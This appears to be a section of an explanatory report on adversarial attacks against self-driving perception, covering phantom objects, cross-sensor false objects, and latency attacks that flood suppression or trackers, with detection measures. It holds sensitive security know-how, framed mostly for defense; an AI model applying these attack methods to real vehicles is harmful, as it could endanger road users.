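A missing cluster of lidar points is strong evidence that a reported object is not there at close range, but weak evidence far away, because distant objects return few points. In KITTI, Hau and colleagues counted an average of 2,040 points on a car at 5 to 10 metres, but only 36 on a car and 16 on a pedestrian at 45 to 50 metres. For road signs, lidar can confirm that a board exists but not what is printed on it.

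A car with several sensors still needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. The Tesla that braked for the projected pedestrian also had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Nassi and colleagues suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and reacts to an object even if only the camera detects it. A majority vote cannot resolve a conflict between two sensors, and with three or more it works only if the attacker controls a minority.

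If hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the chance that the pedestrian is real exceeds about 0.1%. Suppose one in 10,000 reported objects is false and a check wrongly flags 6.9% of real objects, as Shadow-Catcher does. About 99.9% of the objects it flags are then real. Such a flag doesn't justify ignoring a pedestrian, but it can justify a milder response, such as slowing down early and collecting more frames. You et al. also recommend that the car prioritise avoiding a collision, because the check can be wrong.

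Agreement between sensors does not prove that an object is real either. In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) inserted matching false objects into the camera images and lidar scans of 400 KITTI scenes, and the perception model reported 85.5% of them. They simulated the effect in the data and did not build the laser equipment, which would have to keep both illusions aligned on a moving car. They placed the objects 20 to 40 metres ahead, outside Shadow-Catcher's reliable range.

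### Floods of false boxes

Chen and colleagues describe Overload as a variant of the appearing attack. It floods non-maximum suppression with false candidates to slow the system down. Suppression compares candidates in pairs, so the work it does grows with the square of their number: 28 candidates form 378 pairs, and 24,000 form 288 million. On a Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and cameras, the median time per image rose from 16 to 218 milliseconds. On an A100, a data-centre graphics card, the average rose from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

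Counting the candidates reveals this attack easily. In the listed clean images, suppression received at most 234 candidates and kept at most 21 boxes. In the attacked images, it received at least 4,098 and kept at least 1,131. Processing time is a less reliable sign. The least affected image took 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 16.9 for the slowest clean one, and other software on the same device can cause a delay of that size. Neither measure helps against an ordinary appearing attack, which may add only a single car.

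The defender has to count boxes before suppression. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes limits on the candidates that enter suppression from limits on the boxes that leave it. Only limits on candidates reduce the computation, although Chen and colleagues warn that a strict limit may discard real objects. Limits on the output can also conceal the attack if the defender counts only final boxes. In EVADE, an evaluation that Gu and colleagues review, cutting the maximum output from 300 boxes to 10 left 6 to 8 boxes in attacked images and 5 in clean ones.

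EVADE also questions how serious these attacks are in practice. It found that they did not transfer between YOLO versions or model sizes. It also concluded that no attack could produce enough candidates to make suppression on a graphics card exceed a time limit of 100 to 500 milliseconds, but it based this on timing suppression with artificial candidates rather than running each attack on each device.

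Object detectors that do not use suppression, such as YOLO26, avoid this bottleneck, but false boxes can still overload the tracker. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks such systems. According to Gu and colleagues, the detector's processing time stayed within 1% of normal, so timing the detector would not reveal the attack. With changes limited to 8 brightness steps, the whole system took 9% to 47% longer with one common tracker but still met its deadline of 33 milliseconds per frame. With a limit of 32 steps, it took up to 13.5 times as long with another tracker and missed every deadline.

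The number of active tracks is a better warning sign, because false tracks accumulate from frame to frame. In a test of SlowTrack, an earlier attack, the average number of tracks rose from about 20 to 1,678, and tracking time rose from 3 to 140 milliseconds.
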